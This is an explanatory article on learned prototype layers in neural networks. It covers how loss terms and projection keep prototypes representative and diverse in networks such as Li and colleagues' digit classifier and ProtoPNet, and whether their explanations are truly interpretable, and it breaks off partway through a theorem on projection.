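# Learned prototypes in neural networks: how they are kept representative and diverse, and whether they are interpretable

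## What a prototype layer is and what it is meant to explain

A prototype layer is the part of a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of typical cases, or prototypes, which the network has learned from its training data. For example, a network can classify a photograph of a bird by measuring how closely it resembles several typical birds, or typical heads and wings, and adding up the evidence for each species. Researchers want these comparisons to also explain the classification, since a person can look at the prototypes and see what the input resembled. Most of the work concerns images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of networks whose prototypes stand for parts of an input, reviews 53 papers, of which 42 deal with images, four with sequences and two with text.

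An encoder, which is an ordinary deep network, first turns the input into a vector, or list of numbers. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Each prototype is also a vector in this space, so the prototype layer can measure its distance from the encoded input. To score a class, the final layer multiplies each prototype's distance, or a similarity score derived from it, by a weight specific to that prototype and class, then adds up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, found this arrangement in most of the deep prototype networks they compared. They trace it back to LeNet5, a 1998 digit recogniser whose last layer measured the similarity between the input and a stored model of each class.

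Comparing inputs directly, pixel by pixel, works badly because two pictures of the same digit can differ in many pixels if one sits slightly to the left of the other. Prototypes made of pixels also need many parameters. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that a classical prototype classifier with one prototype per class would need 150 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a standard deep network needs 26 million. A learned latent space solves both problems, but it is more complicated and harder to follow than pixel comparison because every distance depends on an encoder that nobody can easily inspect.

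### The claim that the network explains itself

People usually explain a neural network by training it for accuracy and then applying a second procedure to the finished network, such as one that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning Through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) object to these post-hoc explanations because the choice of procedure shapes the result. Different procedures can easily give convincing but conflicting explanations of the same classification, none of them the real reason for it. Their main example is activation maximisation, which searches for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. The resulting images tend to be grey and unreadable, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. The final picture then reflects the constraints as well as the network's computation.

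A prototype network is meant to avoid this difficulty because it computes its answer from the same comparisons that the user sees. Li and colleagues call its explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". According to the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, the case for built-in interpretability rests on three premises: the final layer is a simple linear sum, the decision depends only on comparisons with prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but training has to make the prototypes meaningful to people.

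Explaining by example is older than deep prototype networks. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) picked real training examples as prototypes so that a specialist could grasp a large dataset from a short list. The prototypes of a class had to be few, close to as many members of that class as possible, and close to few members of other classes. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorted data into clusters and described each cluster by one actual observation and the features that matter for it. In an experiment, 24 people assigned recipes to clusters and got 85.9% right when shown the ingredients of a prototype recipe, against 71.3% when shown the top ingredients from a standard topic model.

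### Whole inputs, parts, and how to show them

A prototype can stand for a whole input or for part of one. In the network of Li and colleagues, the encoder produces a single vector for the entire image, and each prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network compares one whole digit with another. A part prototype needs an encoder that keeps some spatial layout and produces a grid of vectors, each for one region of the image. The prototype layer compares the part prototype with every vector in the grid and keeps the best match. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version as ProtoPNet, with a seven-by-seven grid for bird photographs. An explanation can then identify a specific region of the photograph that resembles, for example, a typical wing. With a whole-image prototype, the user has to guess which feature made the two images similar.

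Birds became the standard subject for part prototypes because of one dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species through Flickr image searches, with about 60 photographs for most species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, filtered the photographs and marked 15 body parts in each one. Five workers marked each part, and the median of their answers became its official location. The dataset also has 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as belly colour. Many sparrow species look almost the same even to expert bird watchers, so a classifier has to use small local differences. Researchers can use the marked body parts to check where a prototype responds. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also occur in ImageNet. ProtoPNet's encoders, like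 many others, started from filters trained on ImageNet, so some test photographs may already have been used to train them.

A prototype is a list of numbers, so it has to be turned into a picture before a person can see what it represents. One way to do this, used by Li and colleagues, is to pass the prototype through a decoder, a second network trained to turn latent vectors back into images. On handwritten digits, their decoded prototypes look sharp and realistic. Decoding can also show what information the encoder has discarded. When Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise the angle from which a car is seen, all eleven decoded prototypes came out in the same "average" colour, and they concluded that the network had learned to ignore colour for this task. However, Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for datasets of natural images.

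The alternative is to display the training example, or the patch of one, whose encoding is nearest to the prototype. The user then always sees a real image, but it includes colour, background and lighting, which may not have affected the encoding. If the prototype is some distance from its nearest example, the image also only approximates it, so ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto the encoding of a training patch before showing it.

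The word "prototype" has a separate meaning in few-shot learning, the problem of recognising new classes from a handful of examples each. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) encodes the available examples of a class and uses the average of the encodings as that class's only prototype. The network computes new prototypes for each set of examples it receives. The probability that a new input belongs to a class is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance to the class's prototype, so the most probable class is the one with the nearest prototype. The network of Li and colleagues follows the same formula if it has one prototype per class and its weights are fixed at −1 for the matching class and 0 elsewhere. The difference is that Li and colleagues train their prototypes to lie close to real examples, because they intend to show them to people.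 The averages in few-shot learning aren't meant to be looked at, and nothing makes them resemble any particular example.

### The digit network of Li and colleagues

The network takes 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a classic test collection. Its encoder reduces the 784 pixel values to 40 numbers between 0 and 1, using four convolutional layers that apply small filters across the image and shrink it. A decoder with the mirror-image structure rebuilds the picture from those 40 numbers, and together the two form an autoencoder. The network also has 15 prototypes between the encoder and the class scores, which begin as random points in the 40-dimensional latent space.

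Write z for the encoded image and pⱼ for the j-th prototype. The prototype layer computes 15 squared distances, dⱼ = ‖z − pⱼ‖². The score of class k is the weighted sum of these distances,

sₖ = wₖ₁d₁ + wₖ₂d₂ + … + wₖ₁₅d₁₅,

and a softmax function converts the ten scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The network learns the weights because nobody knows in advance how many prototypes each digit needs. Training minimises the classification error and the reconstruction error of the autoencoder, along with two further terms that tie prototypes and training examples to each other.

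After training, the network classified 99.22% of the test images correctly. A version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer reached 99.24%, and a plain convolutional network reached 99.23%, so the prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. When the 15 prototypes are decoded, three look like a 6, three like a 2, two like a 3, and one like each of the other seven digits. The three 6s differ in the shape and angle of the loop, much as handwritten 6s do.

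Almost every prototype has its most negative weight on the class it resembles, because the layer passes on distances, not similarities. If an image is far from the typical 7, the large distance is multiplied by a weight of −22.36, which greatly lowers the score for class 7. The exception is one of the three prototypes that look like a 2. Its weight for class 2 is −2.69, but its weights for classes 7 and 8 are more negative, at −4.82 and −4.14. Li and colleagues regard it as shared among the three digits and point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail. A user who saw only the decoded picture would take it for a 2 and miss its stronger effects on classes 7 and 8.

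### How the network recognises a 6

Li and colleagues publish all 15 distances for one test image of a 6, along with the full weight matrix, so anyone can redo the sum. The table lists the prototypes from nearest to farthest. Each contribution is the prototype's distance multiplied by its weight for that class.

| Prototype looks like | Distance | Weight for class 6 | Contribution to class 6 | Weight for class 0 | Contribution to class 0 |
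|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.15 | −11.20 | −1.68 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.29 | −11.12 | −3.22 | −5.52 | −1.60 |
| 6 | 0.41 | −10.56 | −4.33 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 1.27 | −25.66 | −17.96 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 5.98 | 5.26 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 3.11 | 3.05 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.82 | 5.06 | 6.48 |
| 2 (shared with 7 and 8) | 1.28 | 2.76 | 3.53 | −1.31 | −1.68 |
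| 2 | 1.40 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.49 | 1.71 | 2.48 |
| 9 | 1.47 | 4.40 | 6.47 | 2.84 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.49 | 3.71 | 2.72 | 4.05 |
| 7 | 1.55 | 2.44 | 3.78 | −1.22 | −1.89 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 3.01 | 5.09 | 4.77 | 8.06 |
| **Score** | | | **24.3** | | **10.2** |

Class 6 has the highest score, about 24.3, followed by class 0 with about 10.2, class 5 with 8.5 and class 8 with 4.0. The remaining six classes have negative scores. After the softmax, a lead of 14 gives odds of more than a million to one, which is consistent with the 99.99% probability that Li and colleagues report.

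The score for class 6 is high because the twelve prototypes that don't look like a 6 add 33.6 to it. The largest single contribution, 6.5, comes from the prototype of a 9. The three prototypes that look like a 6 together contribute −9.2, and the nearest of them, at a distance of 0.15, contributes about −1.7. The obvious caption for this decision, "it looks like this 6" next to a picture of the nearest prototype, would therefore misstate why the score is high.

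Resemblance still matters, but only by reducing the penalty to a class's score. The weights between the 6s and class 6 are negative, and squared distances are never negative, so even a perfect match would contribute zero. If the image had been 1.3 away from each of the three 6s, about as far as it is from the 4, and its other distances had stayed the same, class 6 would have scored about −9 and lost.

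The individual contributions also need careful interpretation, because the softmax depends only on differences between class scores. Adding the same number to all ten weights of a prototype would change its whole row of contributions without changing any prediction. The margin between two classes avoids this ambiguity, but here the result is even less intuitive. Class 6 leads class 0 by 14.2 points. The three prototypes of 6s reduce that lead by 7.8, while the prototype of the 0 increases it by 19.2, mainly because its weight of −25.66 takes 18 points away from class 0. Without that prototype, class 0 would win by 28.1 to 23.1. In short, the image is classified as a 6 and not a 0 because it is too far from the typical 0.

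This is consistent with Li and colleagues' description of the mechanism as elimination, in which distant prototypes lower the scores of the wrong classes until only the right class has a comparatively high score. The problem is the caption. The image does look like this 6, and the network did compute that distance, but the distance is only one small term out of fifteen.

### How much a short explanation leaves out

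Most later networks convert distances into similarity scores, which are high when a prototype is near, and give each class positive weights on its own prototypes. A close match then raises that class's score, as a user would expect. But Saralajew and colleagues point out that the nearest prototypes may not determine the class, because if nothing constrains the weights, a weak match with a large weight can add more to the score than a strong match with a small one. Their example is PIP-Net, a part-prototype network that allows no negative weights. After training on CUB, its average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so the same degree of similarity added on average 1.6 times as much to the blue jay's score as to the green jay's.

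Two inputs can share an explanation but be assigned to different classes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an invented example with two penguin species and five part prototypes. In the first image, the prototype for a royal penguin's beak has a similarity of 8 and no other prototype exceeds 3. The scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. In the second image, the royal beak again has a similarity of 8, but the emperor penguin's beak and yellow neck patch now reach 6 and 7. The royal penguin score stays at 115 while the emperor penguin score rises to 137, so the prediction changes to emperor penguin. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would display the same royal beak for both images. ProtoPNet-style explanations show a fixed number of top matches, and the method does not ensure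 that those matches are enough to determine the prediction. Soria and colleagues propose listing as many comparisons as are needed to guarantee the class.

Listing every number behind a ProtoPNet class score is hardly practical. The usual configuration for CUB has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and all 2,000 can affect the score of any one species. Each has a similarity and a weight, so *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) counts 4,000 numbers behind a single score. The same paper replaces the weighted layer with a sum of the ten similarities that belong to each species, which leaves ten numbers per score. A user who wants to know why one species scored higher than another then has twenty similarities to look at.

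Even a complete list is based on similarities that the encoder produced, so it cannot explain why the encoder placed two images close together. Saralajew and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call these networks interpretable. They argue that a network with a well-designed final layer is at best "partially interpretable", since it gives insight only into the last step of the classification. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that their own network allows a user to "partially trace the path of classification".

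## Loss terms that tie prototypes to the training data

The 15 prototypes of the digit network start as random points in the latent space, which may not decode to anything recognisable. Training for accuracy alone doesn't correct this, because a network can classify well using distances to points that don't resemble digits. Li and colleagues therefore add two terms to the training loss that pull prototypes and encoded training examples towards each other.

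### The full objective

Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification error: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training images. R is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's version of it. The other two terms compare the m prototypes p₁, …, pₘ with the n encoded training examples z₁, …, zₙ:

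R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − zᵢ‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖²

R₁, the representativeness term, is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest encoded example. R₂, the coverage term, is the average squared distance from each encoded example to its nearest prototype. Li and colleagues set all three weights to 0.05, so one unit of classification error counts as much as 20 units of any other term. They train the encoder, decoder, prototypes and class weights together from the start.

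The argument for R₁ relies on the decoder being a continuous function. Nearby points in the latent space should decode to similar images, so a prototype close to a real example should look like a real image. A prototype far from the data is not guaranteed to, because the decoder was not trained on points in that region. *ProtoVAE* (2022), a later network with decoded prototypes, identifies poor reconstructions of distant prototypes as a risk and uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a smoother latent space, to reduce it.

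Later papers rename or renumber these two terms, which makes their formulas easy to misread. In *Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification*, Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl (2021) call R₁ "similarity" and R₂ "coverage", and they sum unsquared distances, whereas Li and colleagues average squared distances. In *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-matching*, Chen, Dong and Peng (2024) apply the original formulas to gearbox vibrations but swap the labels R₁ and R₂, so their R₁ is the coverage term.

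### What each term moves

Suppose z is the encoded example nearest to prototype pⱼ. The derivative of R₁ with respect to pⱼ is (2/m)(pⱼ − z), so a training step moves the prototype towards z. The derivative with respect to z has the same size and the opposite sign, and backpropagating it changes the encoder's weights so that z also moves towards the prototype. No other example affects this prototype's share of R₁, however close it is, so with 15 prototypes, R₁ acts on at most 15 examples at a time.

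R₂ pulls every example and its nearest prototype towards each other, so a prototype that is the nearest one to many examples is pulled by all of them. Only R₁ and the classification error can move a prototype that is not the nearest one to any example.

Neither formula contains class labels, so a prototype can satisfy R₁ by being close to an example of any class, and an example can satisfy R₂ by being close to a prototype that mainly counts as evidence for another class. The classification error can correct these mismatches only indirectly, by shaping the latent space and the class weights.

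Computing R₁ exactly would mean encoding all 55,000 training digits again at every training step, because each step changes the encoder and therefore the position of every example. Li and colleagues instead look for the nearest example only in the current minibatch, the random sample of 250 images used for that step. The nearest example in a sample can't be closer than the nearest in the whole set, so the minibatch version of R₁ overstates the true distance. It also pulls the prototype toward a new example at each step, which tends to keep the prototype in a well-populated region without fixing it to any one image.

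A batch of 250 images holds about 25 of each of the ten digits, so a suitable target is nearly always present. The same batch size would give little more than one photograph for each of the 200 bird species in CUB, and many prototypes would be pulled towards birds of the wrong species. R₂ avoids this problem because its minimum is taken over the prototypes, which are all available at every step.

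### A one-dimensional example

The interaction of the two terms is easiest to see in a one-dimensional latent space with three encoded examples fixed at 0, 1 and 10.

| Positions of the prototypes | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 33.67 |
| 0.5 and 10 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 0.5, 10 and 10 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0, 1 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

With two prototypes at 0, R₁ is zero because each lies on a real example. R₂ is large, (0 + 1 + 100)/3 = 33.67, because the example at 10 has no prototype near it. Moving the prototypes to 0.5 and 10 makes both terms small.

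Adding a third prototype on top of the one at 10 leaves R₂ unchanged, because every example is as far from its nearest prototype as before. R₁ falls from 0.125 to 0.083, because the duplicate adds a distance of zero to the average. Placing one prototype on each example would reduce both terms to zero, but training can't reach that arrangement from here because the duplicate sits exactly on its example and neither term moves it. R₂ therefore spreads prototypes out only while some examples have no prototype nearby. After that, spare prototypes can pile up without increasing either term, so removing duplicates requires a separate diversity penalty or another method.

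The two terms can also work against each other. Suppose both prototypes start at 0 again, the terms have equal weight, and one prototype is moved slightly to the right. R₂ pulls it towards the uncovered example at 10, but once it passes 1, R₁ pulls it back towards the example there, which is its nearest. The prototype stops where the two pulls balance, at 4.6, far from any data. If R₂ has more than 1.5 times the weight of R₁, the prototype gets past 5.5, the midpoint between 1 and 10, and both terms then pull it to 10.

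Real training is less rigid than this, because the encoder also moves the examples and the targets change with each batch. But the conflict also occurs outside the toy case. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoTEx*, a prototype network for text, describe the terms as competing and alternate between two training loops. The first updates only the prototypes, using R₁. The second holds the prototypes fixed and trains the encoder and the class weights, using R₂ and the classification error.

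### The coverage term as k-means

When the encoder is fixed, R₂ is the objective of k-means, the standard method for dividing data into a chosen number of clusters. K-means looks for the cluster centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre. R₂ is this sum divided by the number of examples, with the prototypes as centres.

For a given assignment of examples to prototypes, R₂ is lowest when each prototype is at the average of its examples. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) proves that this position is unique, and that with fixed encodings, two prototypes with different sets of examples almost never end up in the same place. This guarantee no longer holds when the encoder is trained at the same time, and it doesn't cover a prototype that has no examples.

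An average also need not resemble anything in the data. In the one-dimensional case, R₂ alone would leave a prototype at 0.5, halfway between two examples. Adding R₁ with equal weight moves it to about 0.29 or 0.71, closer to one of them. R₁ thus moves a prototype from the cluster centre towards a typical case, though not exactly onto one.

The result of k-means depends heavily on where the centres start. *Autoencoder Based Deep Clustering of Point Clouds* (2026) notes that a poor start can leave all the data in a few clusters, or even one, and guards against this with k-means++, which picks starting centres from the data and favours points far from those it has already picked. The digit network instead starts its prototypes at random points in a 40-dimensional cube, so some may not be the nearest prototype to any example at first, and R₂ can't bring those into use.

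### The comparison with vector quantisation

Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a limited list called a codebook. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built it into an autoencoder, the VQ-VAE, whose decoder receives only the codebook entry. Their loss contains two terms that look much like R₁ and R₂. The codebook loss moves entries towards the encoded inputs, and the commitment loss moves encoded inputs towards the entries.

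R₂ corresponds to both the codebook loss and the commitment loss in VQ-VAE, and R₁ corresponds to neither. Both VQ-VAE losses equal the squared distance from an encoded input to its nearest codebook entry. A "stop-gradient" makes training treat the encoder's output as a constant in the codebook loss, so that only the entry moves, and treat the entry as a constant in the commitment loss, so that only the encoder's output moves. R₂ measures the same distance but lets both move, so its gradient equals the sum of the two losses' gradients when they have equal weight. Van den Oord and colleagues gave the commitment loss a weight of 0.25 and found that results barely changed for weights between 0.1 and 2.0.

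R₁ starts from each prototype and searches for the nearest encoded input. The VQ-VAE has no such term, so a codebook entry that is not the nearest one to any input stays where it is. In a compression system, this wastes capacity but does little other harm, because users never see the entries. A prototype network, however, would show users such a vector as a typical case.

Van den Oord and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the codebook loss with a minibatch form of the k-means update, which sets each entry to a running average of the encodings assigned to it.

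### Why a small loss may mean little

R₁ and R₂ are distances in a space that the network creates, and nothing fixes the scale of that space. If the encoder's outputs and the prototypes all shrink to a tenth of their size, both terms fall to a hundredth of their value, but each prototype keeps the same neighbours at the same relative distances. The rest of the network can compensate exactly. Class weights a hundred times larger restore the old class scores, and a decoder whose first layer has weights ten times larger rebuilds the same images. The total loss therefore goes down without any improvement in the explanations.

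An extreme form of this is well known in deep clustering, where a network learns an encoder and cluster centres together without labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces* that if the network is trained only on the clustering loss, an encoder that maps every input to zero is a perfect solution. They rule this out by adding a reconstruction error, because a decoder can't rebuild different inputs from the same vector. In Li and colleagues' network, the classification error also guards against this, because the network can't tell the ten digits apart if it encodes them all as the same point.

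A reconstruction loss does not prevent the latent space from shrinking short of that point. Moradi Fard, Thonet and Gaussier (2018), in *Deep k-Means*, observe that the clustering loss can become arbitrarily small without making reconstruction worse. A penalty on large weights should help, because a shrunken space needs a decoder with large weights. They tried one, saw no difference in their results, and concluded that the problem may not matter much in practice. *Deep Clustering with Associative Memories* (2026) argues that the decoder can adapt to keep reconstruction error low while the clustering loss reshapes the latent space, but only if the two losses are suitably weighted, and a suitable weight can be hard to find.

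The digit network's encoder also ends in a sigmoid, which confines each of the 40 outputs to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues chose it so that they could scatter the initial prototypes over the whole space. The sigmoid limits how far apart encodings can be but not how close, so they can still crowd into a small part of this 40-dimensional cube. The published distances suggest that they do. Two random points in the cube have an average squared distance of about 6.7, but the test image of a 6 is only 1.69 from its farthest prototype. The class weights reach −25.66. Shrinking the encodings would produce both small distances and large weights, though a set of similar images might occupy a small region anyway.

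Van den Oord and colleagues added the commitment loss to the VQ-VAE partly because the encoder's outputs can grow without limit if the codebook learns more slowly than the encoder. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (2026) attributes this growth to the reconstruction error. Distance terms such as R₂ pull the outputs inwards, so the final size of the latent space depends on the loss weights as well as the data.

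Raw values of R₁ and R₂ therefore can't show that one network's prototypes are more representative than another's. A fair comparison divides them by a measure of how spread out the encodings are. Chen, Dong and Peng report a similar ratio, the average distance of examples from the centre of their class divided by the average distance between class centres. Shrinking all the encodings uniformly leaves this ratio unchanged. Over four levels of added noise, it averaged 0.270 for their prototype network and 0.372 for the same autoencoder with an ordinary classifier, so the prototype network's classes were tighter relative to the gaps between them. But the prototype network also added a prototype layer and a small diversity term, so the improvement can't be attributed to R₁ and R₂ alone.

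### What the car experiment shows

Li and colleagues tested the importance of each term on rendered images of cars. The network had to identify which of 11 angles each car was seen from. The training set had 1,859 images of 169 cars, and the test set had 154 images of 14 other cars. With 11 prototypes, the network classified 144 of the test images correctly (93.5%). A version with no decoder and an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes classified 145 correctly (94.2%).

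The gap on MNIST was just as small, at one or two test images out of 10,000. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing, the network reached 89.95% accuracy, within the 87.6% to 92.5% range that Li and colleagues quote for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

The terms may also help accuracy. Li and colleagues noticed that R₁ and R₂ seemed to reduce overfitting, and the car network did fit its training images slightly less closely than the ordinary one (98.2% against 99.8%). Chen, Dong and Peng found that accuracy on gearbox faults rose as they increased the weights of R₁, R₂ and the diversity term from zero, but they raised all three together, so it is unclear which helped.

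To see what the terms do for the prototypes, Li and colleagues retrained the car network with one or both removed and decoded the results:

| Terms in the loss | Decoded prototypes |
|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ | Recognisable cars at different angles |
| R₂ only | Do not look like real images |
| R₁ only | Some resemble one another, and the set does not represent all the data |
| Neither | Do not look like real images |

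The pictures match the one-dimensional example. Without R₂, several prototypes can end up near the same few examples while R₁ stays low. Without R₁, a prototype can be an average of several examples, or far from all of them, where the decoder can't produce a realistic picture.

This evidence consists of pictures from one small dataset, with no measurements, so readers have to judge by eye which prototypes look real and which look alike. The pictures also can't show how much the outcome would vary with another random start or with weights other than 0.05.

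Li and colleagues also claim that R₂ keeps explanations faithful by forcing the network to use nearby prototypes. R₂ ensures that a nearby prototype exists, but it doesn't influence the class weights. Their own digit example is evidence against the claim, because the image of a 6 got its high score from the twelve prototypes that don't look like a 6.

### Measurements of how far the prototypes spread

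Two later studies counted how many different training examples the prototypes represent. Das and colleagues trained 20 prototypes to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles, then listed the five training sentences nearest to each. The lists contained only 17 distinct sentences out of a possible 100. Das and colleagues explain that R₁ and R₂ only keep a prototype and some example close to each other, and do nothing to separate prototypes within a class.

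The number rose to 88 when they normalised the distances (subtracted the average and divided by the spread) before using them. This also raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, from 0.69 to 0.75. Normalising also removes the reward for shrinking the distances, since shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the normalised values unchanged. This is useful here because Das and colleagues had dropped the reconstruction error, which made their training unstable.

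*Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) found milder duplication. The study applied the original loss to heart recordings of preterm infants, using ten prototypes, and scored the result on a scale where 1 means that every prototype has a different nearest training example. The average score was 0.83, about what ten prototypes would get if three pairs each shared a nearest example. On breathing recordings, the average was 0.96.

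According to Gee and colleagues, prototypes spread out well on MNIST because the ten digits already form separate clusters in the latent space. They found that when classes overlap, as mild and severe slowing of the heart do, prototypes move to extreme cases at the edge of the data, and the network can then do worse in the overlapping region, where classification is hardest.

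## Replacing prototypes with real image patches

The digit network needs R₁ to keep its prototypes close to real data, because its decoder produces realistic images only from points close to real data. ProtoPNet has no decoder. It displays each prototype as a patch of a training photograph, and during training it moves the prototype onto the encoding of that patch. This step, called projection, serves the same purpose as R₁ without a loss term. Several later networks have changed or dropped it.

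### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet's encoder is a standard image network, such as ResNet, with two small extra layers that set the length of its output vectors. It turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patch vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a single vector of the same length.

The prototype layer measures the squared distance between a prototype p and each patch vector z, then converts it into a similarity:

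similarity(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The small positive constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. Similarity is close to 0 for distant patches and rises steeply near the prototype. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6.

Max pooling then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. The result measures how well the best patch matches, regardless of its location or whether other patches match too. To show the match to a user, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest box that contains the top 5% of values.

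The final layer adds up the weighted similarities of all 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matches a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.50, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.18 to add 7.67 points to the species' score. The wing adds 4.95 and a third match adds 4.31. These three displayed matches supply only about half of the species' total of 32.7. The red-cockaded woodpecker scores 16.9.

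### Three stages of training

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the encoder and the prototypes together while holding the final layer fixed. In that layer, each class has a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on all others. If a patch from a sparrow image is too close to a warbler prototype, the sparrow's score falls and the classification error rises, so the encoder learns to keep the two apart.

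The loss in this stage is E + λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep, where E is the classification error. Write Zᵢ for the 49 patch vectors of training image i, and P(yᵢ) for the prototypes of its class. The cluster cost and the separation cost are

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min_{p in P(yᵢ)} min_{z in Zᵢ} ‖z − p‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min_{p not in P(yᵢ)} min_{z in Zᵢ} ‖z − p‖²

The cluster cost is the average squared distance between an image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of the image's class. The separation cost is the negative of the corresponding average for the nearest prototype of any other class, so training lowers this cost by increasing the distance.

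The second stage is projection. The third refits the final layer while the encoder and the prototypes stay fixed. Its loss also penalizes the absolute size of the weights between each class and the prototypes of other classes, which pushes those weights from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues use this penalty to avoid explanations by elimination, like those of the digit network. The three stages can be repeated.

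### What the two costs leave open

The cluster cost is a coverage term like R₂, but it works within each class. It pulls only one of each image's 49 patches towards a prototype, whereas R₂ pulls every encoded example, so the other 48 patches can be far from every prototype.

The cluster cost therefore does little to spread prototypes out. Suppose that every image of a species has a head patch at 0 and a wing patch at 5 in a one-dimensional latent space. The cluster cost is zero if two prototypes are both at 0, and also if one is at 0 and the other at 5. R₂ would pull a prototype at 0 towards the wing patches, but the cluster cost does not, because every image already has a head patch that matches a prototype.

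The separation cost doesn't prevent duplicate prototypes, because it compares images only with the prototypes of other classes. If two prototypes of the same species coincide, removing one changes neither cost. Duplication may even lower the classification error, because with every weight fixed at 1, ten copies of the most distinctive part add ten times its similarity to the score.

Chen and colleagues' examples show some crowding, though they present them as evidence of a well-organised latent space. The three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all show wings, and the three nearest to a cardinal all show heads. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows two rows of ProtoPNet patches as an example of duplicate prototypes.

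### Projection

For a prototype of class k, projection searches every patch of every training image in that class and replaces the prototype with the nearest one:

p ← the z closest to p, among all patches of training images of class k

With about 30 training photographs per species, each prototype has around 1,470 candidate patches. The search takes one pass through the training set, whereas computing R₁ exactly would take a full pass at every training step.

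After projection, every prototype equals the encoder's output for a real patch of its own class, so it represents that patch exactly. If training returns to the first stage, the encoder changes and its output for the patch no longer matches the prototype. Refitting the final layer preserves the match because it changes neither the encoder nor the prototypes.

A real patch may still show background instead of a bird. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes respond to the background, typically those whose nearest training patches come from several classes, and proposed a pruning step to remove them. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied this step to networks with 2,000 prototypes, and it removed 108 on average. The remaining prototypes highlighted patches much like those highlighted before pruning, and they concluded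 that the step had not effectively removed the background prototypes. Accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, but this drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that the removed prototypes mattered.

Projection can also turn near-duplicates into exact duplicates, since two prototypes with the same nearest patch both move onto it. According to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), BRAIxProtoPNet++ takes each prototype from a different training image to increase diversity. This prevents the same patch from being used twice, but patches from different images can still look alike.

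Even if a prototype's vector exactly matches that of a real image patch, showing the patch does not guarantee that a person will understand what the prototype represents. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that JPEG compression can drastically lower the similarity a network computes between patches that look the same to people.

### When projection leaves the prediction unchanged

Projection changes the prototypes after the encoder has adapted to them, so it could change the predicted class. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it doesn't. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its position before projection, a its position afterwards, and z the image's nearest patch to b. The theorem assumes that:

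- z is still the image's nearest patch after the prototype has moved to a;
- for some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖, and ‖z − b‖ is at most √(1−δ);
- each prototype of a wrong class moves by at most θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ);
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′, with a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and 0 on all others.

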